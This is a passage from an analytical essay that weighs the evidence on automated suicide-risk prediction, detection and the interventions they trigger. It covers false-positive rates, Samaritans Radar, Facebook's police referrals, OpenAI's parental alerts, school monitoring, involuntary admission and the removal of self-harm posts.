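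A model can rank patients well by suicide risk even when very few of its flags are correct. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon et al., 2018) reports separate models for attempts and deaths within 90 days of a visit. After visits to mental health specialists, the model for deaths ranked patients slightly better than the model for attempts, with a C index of 0.861 against 0.851. Among patients in the top 5% of scores on each model, 5.4% attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. Flags for death were correct about a twentieth as often because deaths are so much rarer than attempts. Flagging only the top 1% raised these figures only to 10.4% for attempts and 0.62% for deaths.

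Four of the five models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues singled out as performing well come from this work. The fifth, OxMIS, predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. Researchers had tested only 8% of the 167 reviewed models on new data, and all 167 had design or analysis problems that put their results at high risk of bias. In one check, even Simon's well-performing models for deaths overestimated risk two to four times among the 0.5% of patients with the highest scores, who are the most likely to trigger an action.

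Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argued in an earlier reply to critics, *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, that models shouldn't be judged by positive predictive value, because it depends on where someone sets the threshold. They would rather give clinicians the probability itself to weigh against other facts, such as how much support the patient has at home. This is a reasonable defence of prediction in a clinic, but it doesn't support automated intervention. Software that acts alone must turn the probability into a yes or a no, and the positive predictive value at that threshold determines how many of the people it acts on were wrongly flagged.

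Flags are wrong more often over the short periods that matter for urgent action. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the records of American veterans leaving psychiatric wards. Among the 5% with the highest scores, 1.2% died by suicide within a year, 0.3% within a month and 0.12% within a week. The suicide rate is highest in the first week, at roughly four times the average for the year, but a week is so short that few of the deaths fall within it. Over the few hours that matter for a welfare check, even fewer flags would be right.

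### Why scores near 99% don't carry over

Published detectors often have far better results than any of these, such as the 98% that Song and colleagues reported. Developers usually include many suicidal posts in their test sets, because a test with only two or three would be uninformative. This is sensible for comparing classifiers, but the results are misleading as a forecast of how the classifiers will perform in use.

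If a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%, and half of the posts in its test are suicidal, 98% of its flags are right. Among a million users with OpenAI's base rate of 0.15%, the same classifier would produce 1,470 correct flags and 19,970 false ones, so fewer than 7% would be right.

Even this optimistically assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate outside the test. Real platforms carry song lyrics, jokes, news reports, and posts from bereaved relatives and people describing their recovery. The Dutch detector did worse on posts that merely used the language of suicide.

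MindGuard's training data raises a similar worry because it is artificial. One language model wrote all 5,812 messages while playing a patient, and also labelled them. About 38% of the messages were unsafe, roughly ten times the share in the test. Psychologists played the patients in the test, which was better than testing on more artificial messages. But neither set contains messages from actual patients, and people in distress may express themselves less clearly than a psychologist playing them.

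Balancing the training data can also distort the score. When only one patient in 200 dies by suicide, many developers remove some of the survivors or duplicate the records of those who died until the two groups are equal in size. Half the patients in the resulting data died by suicide, so without a correction, a model trained on it would give an average patient a predicted risk of about 50% when the true figure is 0.5%. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had balanced the data for 41 models and recalibrated only one of those models afterwards. Kessler and colleagues also balanced their data, but then reweighted the records to recover the true probabilities.

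Some of the prediction studies had a more basic fault, which was using information recorded right up to a person's first suicide attempt. A live system can't collect information this way because the date of a future attempt is unknown.

### Errors across groups and languages

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups, and there is little evidence on this. Only 6% of the models and validations that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed came from outside North America, Europe and Australia, and 26 of the 29 validations used American data. A company that offers its chatbot worldwide therefore can't assume these results apply to most of its users.

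Within the United States, *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found no difference in its model's performance between demographic groups, but the estimates for some groups were too imprecise to rule one out. The study also notes that acting on a flag, for example through police visits, may harm some groups more than others, so equal error rates would not guarantee equal harm.

Kessler and colleagues' model shows how a difference could arise. More than 90% of the veterans were men, so the results may not apply to women. One of the ten most important predictors was whether a patient was Black, and in the team's simpler models white patients had a higher estimated risk than Black patients with otherwise similar backgrounds. That may reflect a true difference in suicide rates, but it could still mean that a Black patient in danger needs more warning signs in the record than a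 white patient to reach the same score.

None of these studies measured how often a text classifier misreads someone who writes in a dialect or a second language, or who switches between languages in one message. Health records can't show this, because a diagnosis code is the same whatever language the patient speaks. A text classifier depends on the words themselves, and idioms about death and exhaustion vary from place to place, so it seems likely to miss some people at risk and flag others who aren't. A developer would have to test each language to know how often this happens, even if the classifier did well in English or Dutch.

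### When a low figure may be good enough

Kessler and colleagues accept that positive predictive value will always be low for suicide but deny that this makes a model useless. They argue that the right measure is net benefit, which is the good done by acting on correct flags minus the harm and expense of acting on false ones. If acting is inexpensive and harmless enough, the net benefit can be positive even when nearly every flag is wrong. They compare this to statins, which doctors prescribe to people with mildly raised cholesterol even though fewer than 1% of those people would develop the heart disease the drugs are meant to prevent in any given year.

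They add that a false positive is rarely a healthy person flagged at random. Patients with high scores who don't die by suicide are more likely than others to attempt it, have serious accidents or return to hospital, and extra support might help with those problems too. This is a good point about patients leaving a psychiatric ward, but it is weaker for a general chatbot, where a person flagged by mistake may be a novelist writing about suicide.

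Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study that estimated when acting on a flag is worth the cost in American primary care. At a specificity of 95%, safety planning with follow-up phone calls was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide, or if 0.07% would die by it. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. Simon and colleagues' model for primary care patients exceeded both thresholds for attempts, since 2.5% of the patients it flagged at that specificity attempted suicide. The comparison is loose, because the two studies may not have counted attempts over the same period, but it shows that flags can be useful even when only 2.5% of flagged patients attempt suicide.

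A tool can also save money by identifying people who don't need intensive care. In *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022) used an economic model, not a trial, to estimate that OxMIS would save about £300 per patient assessed. They also estimated that it would slightly improve health, partly because fewer patients would experience the harms of preventive treatment. However, Large and colleagues found that 44% of suicides occurred among lower-risk patients, which is a reason to be cautious about withdrawing care because of a low score.

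The net benefit argument applies to phone calls, safety plans and therapy, but not automatically to police visits or forced admission. Critics and supporters of prediction are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest. Carter and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics, agree that a brief and harmless treatment needs a lower positive predictive value than involuntary admission does. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* rules out relying on these models for coercive measures but describes a use for them in low-risk ones.

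### Compared with what?

Whiting and Fazel object that reviews rarely compare prediction tools with clinicians working without them. In a national survey of psychiatric services in England and Wales, staff had judged more than three-quarters of the patients who died by suicide to be at low or no risk when they last saw them. That is a sensitivity of under 25%, lower than the 56% that Large and colleagues found for structured assessments. The comparison isn't fair, because the survey doesn't show how many false alarms the clinicians raised, and some patients they rightly judged to be in danger may have survived because of the care they then received.

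Other comparisons also suggest that people predict poorly. Carter and Spittal cite a review in which clinicians predicted 31% of repeat self-harm, and 22% of the patients they expected to self-harm again did. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' assessments scored 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 for those within six months, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some of the study's statistical models scored slightly higher.

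The objection therefore refutes one argument for the prohibition, the claim that people forecast suicide well and software doesn't. It doesn't change the number of false flags or settle whether a reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can spot a misunderstanding, which is a different skill from forecasting a death.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET programme scores the suicide risk of patients across its whole health system and selects the 0.1% at highest risk for preventive care, about 35,000 people a year. According to Kessler and colleagues, this group accounts for about 2% of suicides among the system's patients, or 20 times its share of patients. They calculated that their own model could do about twice as well by concentrating on patients leaving psychiatric wards.

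Those figures show whom a model finds, but not whether the care that follows saves lives. Kessler and colleagues say that the extra support they have in mind might not work. In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no prospective study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves decisions or patients' outcomes. They consider such studies, ideally randomised trials, an important step before clinics adopt a model. Another review by Kessler and his co-authors, *Suicide prediction models* (2019), called the tools available at the time suboptimal.

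### Where the premise holds

In nearly every setting researchers have studied, most flags for death by suicide are wrong. Typically at least 94 of every 100 are wrong, and often more than 99, even when the predictions use years of medical records. Flags for suicide attempts are right more often, but about nine in ten were still wrong in the top 1% of risk scores in Simon and colleagues' study. Platforms and chatbot companies usually lack medical records, so they are unlikely to do better.

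For detection, whether most flags are wrong depends on where the classifier runs. Most flags from a good detector may well be right on a crisis forum, but across all the users of a general chatbot, most are probably wrong unless the threshold is very strict. At OpenAI's base rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity would have to flag fewer than about 0.14% of safe users for even half of its flags to be right. That is difficult, but a better model might achieve it by analyzing the conversation in more detail.

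Correctly detecting suicidal thoughts may still be a poor reason for an emergency response. Carter and Spittal report a review of 81 studies in which 1.4% of psychiatric patients with suicidal thoughts died by suicide within about a year, compared with 0.4% of those without. If a company treated each flag on such patients as a forecast of death by suicide within that period, about 98 or 99 in 100 flags would be wrong, even if the system detected suicidal thoughts without error.

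## How intervention can harm the person it is meant to protect

A wrong flag matters only because of the actions it leads to. The second premise of the argument for the prohibition is that serious actions harm people the system wrongly flags, and sometimes people it correctly flags.

A more accurate classifier would spare people who were never suicidal from unnecessary intervention, but a suicidal person could still lose a job because of a compulsory hospital stay. Human review has the same limit. A reviewer can prevent an intervention over a song lyric, but may well call the police when a post really is suicidal, and the visit may make things worse.

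| What happens | Possible harm if the person is not suicidal | Possible harm if the person is suicidal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else learns of the flag | A false belief about their mental health, which is hard to correct | A bully or abuser learns when they are most vulnerable |
| Police visit | Fear, a search, at worst violence | The same, and the visit may deepen the crisis |
| Involuntary admission | Days of lost liberty, perhaps lost pay | The same, and perhaps a higher risk of death afterwards |
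| People learn that a system is watching | They censor jokes, lyrics and fiction | They stop telling anyone |

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, the British charity that runs a 24-hour helpline, launched a free tool called Radar on 29 October 2014. When a Twitter user signed up, Radar scanned the public tweets of every account they followed. If it found a phrase on its list, it emailed the user a link to the tweet, with advice on offering support. The phrases included "help me" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*.

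Nobody at Samaritans read a tweet before the email went out. In Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, the charity's communications director offers this as reassurance about privacy and adds that subscribers could have seen the tweets anyway.

The subscribers had agreed to take part, but Samaritans acknowledges on its page about Radar that it never notified the people they followed or asked for their consent. At first, only organisations that often used the listed phrases could ask to be excluded. After complaints, the charity let individuals ask too, but they had to know that Radar existed and write in.

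Many of the complaints came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter to talk about them. Someone who tweets to a few dozen followers at three in the morning can reasonably expect hardly anyone to notice, even though the tweet is public, but Radar's emails drew attention to such tweets. A petition to close Radar warned that stalkers and bullies could use the emails to target people when they were weakest. Others said they would have to censor themselves, and some mocked the false positives. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. In March 2015 it closed the tool permanently and deleted the data.

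Radar's interventions were about as fully automated as any, but automation caused only some of its problems. A human reviewer could have discarded alerts triggered by jokes, but could not have known which of someone's followers was a violent former partner. The remedy is to let the person who wrote the post choose who gets the alert, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact does for its users. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept, and either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

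The evidence that Radar caused harm is also weaker than Radar's reputation suggests. Critics described how a stalker could use the emails, but neither the charity's account nor the press coverage documents a case of this happening. Radar ran for only nine days, which left little time for such a case to come to light, and the victim might never have known about the email.

### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less choice than adults about who learns that they were flagged. If a parent has linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI notifies the parent when it detects signs of acute distress. It doesn't show the parent the conversation, but that does little to protect a teenager who is afraid of them. A human reviewer might notice if the chat mentions violence at home, but many frightened teenagers won't have mentioned it.

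In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. The law takes effect in July 2027 and is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide.

At present, the more common failure may be that parents receive no alert. *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (L.A. Times, 2026) describes tests in which researchers from the watchdog Common Sense Media posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The accounts registered as their parents received only a handful of alerts. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The tests couldn't show how an alert affects a family,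 because the teenagers were invented.

### Facebook's calls to the police

Facebook expanded its suicide prevention work after several people livestreamed their suicides in early 2017. Trained staff read what the software flagged or users reported and decided whether to call the emergency services. By September 2018, the software's flags had led to more than 1,000 welfare checks, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018). That November, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. His figure is probably higher because it also includes cases that users reported.

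Neither number measures what happened when the police arrived. The best evidence is The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018), for which reporters obtained four police reports through freedom of information requests.

A man in Rock Hill, South Carolina, was livestreaming a suicide attempt. Two people had already called the police but didn't know where he was. A Facebook representative described the surroundings visible in the video and gave the police his phone's coordinates. Officers found him, and he went to hospital.

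In two other cases, Facebook's calls came too late to help. Facebook called the police in Mashpee, Massachusetts, about another livestream at 6:09 one morning, nearly an hour after a neighbouring police force had raised the alarm. Officers had then reached the man within minutes but could not save him. In Macon, Georgia, officers had already found a teenager at her home when Facebook called, and she survived.

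In the fourth report, which is the hardest to judge, a woman in Ohio had posted that she intended to kill herself that day. The officer who took Facebook's call found her quickly, and she denied having suicidal thoughts. He still believed she might harm herself, told her she had to go to hospital either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an assessment.

Of the four alerts, one clearly helped, two made no difference, and the Ohio alert may have saved a woman's life or sent her to hospital unnecessarily. Four reports are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, especially since three involve livestreams, where the danger is unusually obvious.

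Facebook was in a far better position to find out, but it told the Times that it did not track the outcomes of its calls, for privacy reasons. It also did not disclose exactly how its reviewers decided when to call. A Facebook executive argued in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that too much detail could let people game the system. That is a fair reason to keep secret which words the software looks for, but not to withhold a count of how many visits found someone in danger, which needn't identify anybody.

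In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, the health law scholar Mason Marks lists needless confinement, violent encounters with police and an increased risk of suicide among the dangers of AI-based prevention programmes. He considers Facebook's suicide-risk scoring and its calls to police a form of medical practice, and wants regulators to demand the same proof of safety and effectiveness that they would for a treatment. Facebook denied that it was screening anyone's health.

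Facebook did not run the scoring in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health information. Users elsewhere could avoid it only by not posting or by deleting their accounts.

Facebook's staff decided to make the call in each of these four cases, so none was an automated intervention. In Ohio, a police officer then spoke to the woman face to face and still took her to hospital. A rule against automatic police calls would not have changed what happened to her. The Mashpee case may be slight evidence against human review, because review takes time, but the Times does not report when Facebook first noticed the video. Meta counted more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, so any harm these calls do now happens on a larger scale.

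### When police arrive

People can make the same mistakes without software. A woman from Toronto staying in a New York hotel posted song lyrics on Facebook, and an acquaintance reported the post as suicidal. Police came to her room, took some of her belongings and stayed for two hours, according to The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017). She had attempted suicide years before but was not in crisis that day. A classifier would quite possibly have made the same error, and so might a reviewer who knew her history.

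Her visit ended without injury, but some encounters with police end in death. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites the ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who counted 1,362 people with mental health issues killed by American police between 2015 and early August 2020. That is about 240 a year, and 23% of all people killed by police in that period. Critics of Facebook's programme say the danger is greater for Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

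This count covers police killings in general, including those of people whom officers met because of a reported crime or a threat to someone else, so it isn't a death toll for welfare checks. It also leaves out injuries. The risk of a single check can't be calculated from it because there is no matching count of visits, but that risk is probably very small, given how often American police deal with people in distress.

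Even a small risk from police visits matters when most flags are wrong. In the earlier illustration of a detector running across a million chatbot users, the detector flagged about 23 people who were not suicidal for every one who was. If police visited all of them, nearly all the danger would fall on people who had nothing to gain from the visit. The strongest argument for requiring reviewers before any call to the police is that they would remove many of those cases, though they can do much less about how officers behave during a visit.

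In 2018 a Facebook employee in Texas reportedly alerted police in the Indian state of Maharashtra to a young man's post, and Mumbai police went to his home. Indian law allows the police to authorise psychiatric treatment without consent. An employee in Texas can judge the post but is unlikely to know how the local police treat people in distress. In countries where attempting suicide is still a crime, alerting the police could also expose the person to prosecution.

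### Alerts at school

School monitoring software is one of the few sources of evidence on what happens after a large number of alerts. Gaggle, one of the best-known American products, scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other problems. Gaggle's staff check the flags before alerting the school.

The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The alerts covered every kind of problem the software looks for, so this proportion is not an error rate for suicide alerts. But it shows that many false alarms can get past a first human check, or at least that the company's reviewers and the schools disagree about what deserves an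 alert.

Most of the false alarms probably lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation for the pupil. Some alerts in Polk County, Florida, had much greater consequences. The Associated Press counted nearly 500 Gaggle alerts there over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to an involuntary examination under the Baker Act, a state law that allows the authorities to hold someone for a psychiatric assessment. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, and educators credit the software with saving lives. But we can't tell from the count how many of the 72 needed to be held, or how they were doing a month later.

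### After an involuntary admission

Researchers have studied that last question in adults. It is hard to answer because doctors tend to admit the patients who worry them most. If admitted patients later die at a higher rate than others, they may have been more ill from the start.

In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) estimated the effect of admission itself, using cases from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. People who arrive there for an assessment generally see whichever emergency doctor is free next, and some doctors admit far more often than others. Doctors at the 5th percentile admitted 64% of the people they assessed, and those at the 95th percentile admitted 93%. Two similar patients on the same shift could therefore get opposite decisions by chance. The researchers compared later outcomes for patients whose doctors were more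 and less inclined to admit, within the same hospital and shift pattern.

One study of involuntary hospitalization analysed 16,630 first assessments of adults under 65 from June 2014 to the end of 2023. Admission raised the probability of death by suicide or drug overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the probability of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%. Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025) reprints a later version of the study's abstract, in which the estimated probability of death more than doubles instead of nearly doubling.

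These results apply only to what the researchers call judgment calls, the roughly 43% of people assessed whom some doctors would admit and others would release. The study can't show how admission affects people so ill that every doctor would admit them, and admission may well save many of them. The study also excludes anyone under 18, and therefore most pupils in Florida.

Allegheny County may also be unusual. Its doctors admitted 78% of the people they assessed, perhaps partly because a former patient had carried out a shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors admit fewer people, the patients whose admission is a close call are probably more ill, and admission might do them more good.

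One likely reason for the harm is that a hospital stay disrupts the rest of a person's life. Earnings fell by $1,128, or about 19%, in the quarter after the assessment, and more people who had not been homeless in the past year used shelters. The loss of earnings was concentrated among people held for more than five days. Admission didn't noticeably increase the use of outpatient care or medication afterwards, so patients didn't get more continuing treatment to offset the disruption.

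deBoer makes the most detailed objections in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He argues that the admitted patients were more severely ill, that the assumptions behind the comparison are false, and that deaths and violent crimes are too rare for a sample of this size. The comparison between doctors was designed to address severity, and patients' recorded characteristics did not predict which kind of doctor they saw, though unrecorded differences could still matter. His objection about rare events is harder to answer. The judgment calls involved roughly 7,150 people, so the baseline of 1.1% implies only about 80 deaths, which makes the direction of the result more believable than its exact size. The outcome also combines suicides with accidental overdoses, so the estimate doesn't show that suicides alone doubled.

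Emanuel and colleagues cite a Californian study that found no clear evidence that hospital treatment lowered the risk of suicide among people who came to emergency departments after self-harm.

This matters for alerts because a person whom a platform reports is fairly likely to be a judgment call, meaning that doctors might disagree about them. The woman in Ohio, who had written that she would kill herself and then denied it to an officer, seems to be an example. Nobody has tested whether people reported by platforms tend to be judgment calls, and relatives or friends had referred about half the patients in Allegheny County, whereas a company may know a person only from their posts.

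Emanuel and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the assessment, which is closer to what a police visit alone might do. When a relative or friend asks for someone to be assessed, a county official decides whether to approve the request, and if it is approved, police take the person to hospital. Calls go to officials at random, and some officials approve 73% of requests while others approve 95%. The researchers found no significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial harm or benefit.

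This work will be hard to repeat elsewhere. Co-author Pim Welle says in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report* that only 24 of the 50 American states have usable figures on how often involuntary hospitalisation happens. States that can't count these admissions also can't work out how many began with an alert from a social network.

### People who stop talking

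Police visits and hospital stays affect the people a system flags, but fear of them can affect anyone who knows the system exists, even people it would never flag. A suicidal person who expects the police to come if they write honestly about how they feel may write nothing, which leaves no message for a friend to answer or a classifier to flag.

There is good reason to think that fear of intervention keeps some people from speaking openly or seeking help. Some of Radar's critics said they would censor their tweets, and some people avoid helplines because they fear that a call could end in hospital. MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015) mentions a Reddit user who said he was hospitalized against his will after sharing suicidal thoughts, and stories like this probably add to the fear. Dainius Pūras, then the United Nations' expert on the right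 to health, wrote in 2017 that involuntary treatment had left many people afraid to seek help from mental health services.

Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards, but patients in worse condition may also be more likely to be coerced. None of this evidence shows how many people stay silent because of an alert system, and *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes the effect of automated surveillance on people's willingness to contact crisis services as unknown.

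Even a weak deterrent effect could outweigh the direct harms of intervention because it could affect so many people. If fear of a police visit deterred only 1% of the million or more people who discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week, at least 10,000 people would stop doing so. The harm to them would depend on whether the conversations were helping and whether they talked to someone else, such as a friend, instead.

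Human review may not help here. It may reassure people that software alone won't send the police, but it also means a stranger may read what they wrote.

### OpenAI's policy on the police

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of privacy concerns. It reserved the right in the same post to report users who posed an imminent threat to others. Someone planning an attack could therefore expect less privacy than someone planning a suicide, which makes sense if referrals are meant to protect other people.

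OpenAI soon made an exception for minors. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, it promised to contact the authorities about a suicidal user under 18 if harm was imminent and it couldn't reach the parents. When the parental controls launched, MindSite News reported in *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* that human reviewers would decide on each notification and that parents might not hear until hours after the conversation. In the most urgent cases, that would be too late.

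The policy for adults appears unchanged. In April 2026, OpenAI described a policy of notifying the police only about credible and imminent risks to others, and of giving users at risk of self-harm crisis resources and encouraging them to seek help.

OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company published the number in a post about violence and weapons, so most of the referrals presumably concerned threats to others. But it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), and a few could have involved suicidal teenagers.

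OpenAI and Meta have therefore made opposite choices about adults. Meta accepts the harms of police visits in the hope of saving people in immediate danger, while OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes know of such a person and not send anyone. Neither has published the outcome data needed to tell which policy leads to fewer deaths.

### When someone has to come

The case for sending responders is clearest in Rock Hill, where only Facebook could tell the police where the man was. Some police officials and mental health experts told the Times that Facebook had helped officers stop other people who were clearly about to harm themselves. Suicidal crises are also often short. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that most people who attempt suicide have planned it only briefly, so a responder who arrives within minutes may help a person through the worst of it.

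The Rock Hill case is a strong argument against abolishing police referrals but a weaker one for acting on risk scores, because anyone who watched the video could see the danger. A police visit helps most when an attempt is under way, and a classifier then adds little to the decision beyond bringing the video to someone's attention sooner. When a post is ambiguous, a visit is less likely to save a life, but the risk of harm when police arrive is much the same.

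Much of the harm also comes from who responds and what they are allowed to do. Some American cities, including Denver, send mental health workers instead of police to certain calls. A health service can respond more gently still. The Department of Veterans Affairs offers appointments, which veterans can turn down, and other support to those its software selects. The Times reported preliminary findings of fewer deaths from all causes among veterans in the programme than among those outside it. This is only a hopeful sign, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

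If police are the main source of harm, it may be better to keep the alert and change who responds to it. A technology company can't make that change alone. It can pass a case to a crisis team only where one exists and is on duty, and in many places only the police will come to someone's door in the middle of the night.

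## How unsupervised moderation can harm

Police visit a suicidal person to protect that person, but platforms often remove posts about suicide to protect everyone else, which may conflict with the author's interests. Suppose someone writes "I can't do this any more" on a public page late at night. A struggling 14-year-old who doesn't know the author may be better off not seeing the post, but the author may badly need a friend to see it.

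When software automatically deletes flagged posts, a correct flag can do more harm than a false one. Deleting a joke about dying of boredom does very little harm, but deleting a real plea for help may leave its author without a reply. Even with a perfect detector of suicidal thoughts, a platform that automatically deleted every flagged post would silence everyone who wrote honestly about being suicidal.

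### Five posts that look alike to a filter

Meta removes content that encourages suicide or self-injury but lets people discuss them to raise awareness or seek support, according to the page on suicide in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Most readers could apply that rule to the invented examples below, but doing so is harder for software because the posts share so much vocabulary.

| Kind of post | Invented example | Likely effect of removing it |
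|---|---|---|
| Cry for help | "I want to die and I don't know who to tell." | Friends who might answer never see it |
| Recovery story | "Two years ago I wanted to die. Today I started a new job." | The author feels shamed, and readers lose a hopeful story |
| Joke or exaggeration | "If this meeting runs past five I will die." | Annoyance |
| Prevention advice | "If you think a friend is suicidal, ask them directly and listen." | Readers are less able to help |
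| Encouragement | A reply urging a suicidal person to go through with it | The person it was aimed at is safer |

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues trained classifiers on private Instagram messages donated to research by Americans aged 13 to 21. The best model recognised messages that touched on suicide or self-harm with 99% accuracy. It was less accurate at sorting them into personal disclosures, talk about somebody else and exaggeration, scoring 89% on single messages and 91% when given the surrounding conversation. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the team roughly doubled its data with reworded copies of the same conversations.

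The kind of mistakes the model made is more worrying than the number. Of 83 errors that the team categorized, 39 were real disclosures that the model classified as exaggeration, and only 15 were exaggerations that it classified as disclosures. Teenagers joke about death so often that a serious message can look like another joke. Friends' replies often made the meaning clear, since a friend who begs the writer not to do it has understood that an ambiguous message was serious.

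Facebook's classifier also used friends' comments. Card adds that friends tended to ask where the person was in the most serious cases, and offered to talk in less urgent ones. Software that removes a post within seconds prevents those replies, which are some of the best evidence of what the post meant.

Filtering images has a similar problem. *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* examined what 20 young patients of a British mental health service posted around the time they harmed themselves. None of the images showed self-harm. A few mentioned it in words, mostly to encourage people to seek help. A filter for injuries would have missed all of these patients, and a filter for the word "self-harm" would mainly have caught the helpful posts.

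### What a moderation score measures

Many developers use a moderation service such as OpenAI's instead of building their own filter. *Beyond the Flag*, by Krishnan and colleagues, is the fullest test of such services on suicidal posts. It used the 516 Reddit posts mentioned earlier in connection with Californian law. Psychiatrists graded each post on four levels. The lowest level was for posts with no sign that the writer was at risk, such as words of support, worry about a friend or a list of resources. The second was for passive suicidal thoughts, the third for active thoughts with signs of planning, and the highest for a past or imminent attempt.

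OpenAI's moderation tool did poorly on the lowest level, which would include most prevention advice, scoring about 0.4 out of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model following the psychiatrist's written instructions, scored 0.79. In one version of the test, OpenAI's tool also assigned the highest level to 69 of the 123 posts from the second-highest level and to 21 of the 54 posts that expressed only passive thoughts.

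The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The company built the tool to find content that breaks rules, not to grade danger, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between levels by hand. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled the posts and wrote the instructions for the general-purpose models, so those models' advantage partly reflects agreement with him. Two colleagues who labelled 20 of the posts never differed from him by more than one level, which is reassuring, but 20 posts is a small sample.

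The tool's typical self-harm score rose with each level of severity. A triage team could therefore read the highest-scoring posts first, but a platform that automatically deleted everything above a high threshold would delete the posts of the people in most danger.

### When a post disappears

Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, surveyed 5,294 social media users in spring 2022 and interviewed 17. About 95% of respondents had self-harmed, and most were under 25. The researchers asked people whose posts a platform had censored or removed how this had affected them at the time.

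| Reason for the action | People affected | Called it harmful or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 609 | 59% |
| Visible healed scars | 1,047 | 90% |
| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 1,044 | 87% |

People minded moderation most when a platform acted on a post because of their body, and least when the post was actually about self-harm. In focus groups held before the survey, participants described warnings on prom photographs in which old scars were visible. The people who posted them weren't discussing self-harm, but the warnings prompted everyone who saw the pictures to look for signs of it. Nearly nine in ten respondents thought that censoring a post could draw more attention to its author.

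The survey is limited because it relied on the memories of volunteers, many of whom probably had strong feelings about the subject. The researchers also didn't ask whether software or a moderator had made each decision, and a moderator who follows a bad rule about scars does the same damage as software. The table therefore shows how removal feels, but it can't separate out the effect of automation.

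The harm also depends on when a post is removed. Among people who had lost a post about self-harm, half said it was removed within a day, and about a third said removal took between two days and two weeks. The quick removals could have cut off replies while the author was still in crisis. Friends had probably seen the posts that were removed later, but the author may have lost their replies along with the post. About 85% of all respondents wanted the option of keeping a removed post for themselves. That would preserve a diary entry or a kind reply, but friends still couldn't see a plea for help and respond to it.

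When platforms remove posts, people also learn to write in code. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, an analysis of 400 TikTok posts about self-injury, describes communities that offer support while evading the platform's moderation. An interviewee in Marchant and colleagues' study said that when people disguise the word "suicide", moderators don't review the post but anyone can still read it. Platforms then remove posts by newcomers who ask for help in plain words, while the people most practised at evasion keep posting.

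### How many removals platforms reverse

EU law makes large platforms publish how many users complain and how often the complaints succeed. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed 122,195 posts in the EU under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Software removed 86,672 of them, or 71%. Users filed 11,834 complaints, and Instagram restored 4,244 posts after a complaint.

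The number of posts Instagram restored was 36% of the number of complaints, but only 3.5% of the number of removals. The error rate for removals would be near 3.5% if everyone who didn't complain had broken the rules, and near 36% if they had been wronged as often as those who did complain. The true rate is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to complain, but a person in crisis may not have the energy to. These ratios are approximate, since some complaints concern posts removed before 2025.

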